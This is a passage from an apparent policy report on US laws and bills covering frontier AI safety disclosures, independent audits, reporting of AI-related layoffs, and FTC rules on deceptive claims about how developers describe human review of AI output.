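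California's SB 53, New York's amended RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 are state laws on frontier models, the most capable AI models. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes them as sharing a core template. All three require large developers to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. In Illinois, developers must also publish a report with each new model, covering its intended uses and limitations, according to MS Law Group's *Illinois Takes Aim at Frontier AI*.

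This would put a dated statement of purpose on the public record. To test that statement, an outsider would also need a later report on what people did with the model, which the laws don't require.

The law firm Cooley (2026) notes that neither California nor New York requires independent audits. Illinois requires one every year, starting on 1 January 2028 according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The auditors will check whether developers comply with the Act, so a company could pass without knowing whether its customers read anything their agents produce. But according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, a developer's safety plan must cover risks from its own internal use of frontier models. If the plan relies on staff supervising agents, an auditor could ask for evidence that they do.

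### Reporting on jobs

Laws and bills about layoffs address the promise that AI won't replace people. Since 2025, New York has asked employers to disclose on mass-layoff notices whether the cuts are related to AI. Giella (2026) reports in *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* that no notice cited AI in the following year. Yet employers across the US attributed 142,393 job cuts, 21% of the total, to AI between January and November 2026, according to the firm Challenger, Gray and Christmas.

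The two counts cover different places and different kinds of cut, but at least some of those losses very likely involved a large New York employer. Companies seem more willing to attribute job cuts to AI when explaining a strategy to investors than when filling in a government form. Connecticut introduced a similar requirement in October 2026. California's SB 951, which takes effect in July 2027, adds a quarterly statewide summary of job losses due to technology. These notices will reveal little unless employers answer more candidly than they have in New York. They also don't cover the slower hiring that Anthropic's customers described.

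The *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (2025), a U.S. Senate bill, would go further by requiring listed companies and federal agencies to report every quarter how many people they had laid off, hired or retrained substantially because of AI. They would also report jobs they had decided not to refill, but only jobs that someone held during the previous quarter. An insurer that expanded with two new claims handlers instead of five would not have to report the three it didn't hire. Most of the hiring reductions among Anthropic's customers were of this kind.

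New York's proposed AI Labor Information Act might capture more. It would require companies with more than 50 employees to report annually on how AI affects their hiring and business practices (The Post-Journal, *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement*, 2026). Both houses passed it in June. In late August its sponsors were still urging the governor to sign it (New York State Senate, *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act*, 2026). Like the federal bill, it relies on employers' own accounts of what AI caused.

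The AI Workforce PREPARE Act, which senators discussed at the July hearing, would add questions about AI to existing federal surveys and encourage companies to share data. Outsiders could use the results to test claims about whole occupations, but probably not a particular developer's statement.

Only one of these bills deals directly with developers' usage data. The U.S. Senate's *Workforce Transparency Act of 2026* (2026) would let AI companies and their business customers give the Department of Labor aggregate data on how people use AI for tasks such as writing, coding and research, broken down by place and age. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI all support the bill, according to *Warner, Budd Introduce Legislation to Collect Data on AI’s Impact, Guide Lawmakers* (2026), from Sen. Mark Warner's office.

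The bill's terms help explain their support. Participation is voluntary, and federal agencies can't draw adverse conclusions about a company that stays out. The published data must not identify the company that supplied them, so nobody could use them to test Microsoft's or OpenAI's statements. The listed data also leave out the split between augmentation and automation and any information about human review. The bill would still help researchers by standardising task categories across developers. It would also set up a working group on public data that combine workers' ages with their occupations, and such data could make a decline in hiring beginners easier to see.

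### Deceptive claims

US federal law bans deceptive commercial claims about almost any product, and the Federal Trade Commission expects companies to have evidence for factual claims before making them. If a company advertised that its customers' reviewers catch 80% of serious errors, the Commission could ask for the test results. An investigation could therefore reveal a gap between stated and real use, but only after someone had a reason to start one.

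Slogans such as "collaborator" and "in control" may be too vague for a regulator to prove false, so a developer that replaced them with the forecasts in the first table would take on more legal risk than a rival that kept them. Lawmakers could reduce this risk by protecting developers that publish honest forecasts that turn out to be wrong. US securities law already gives listed companies some protection of this kind for financial forecasts that come with meaningful warnings.
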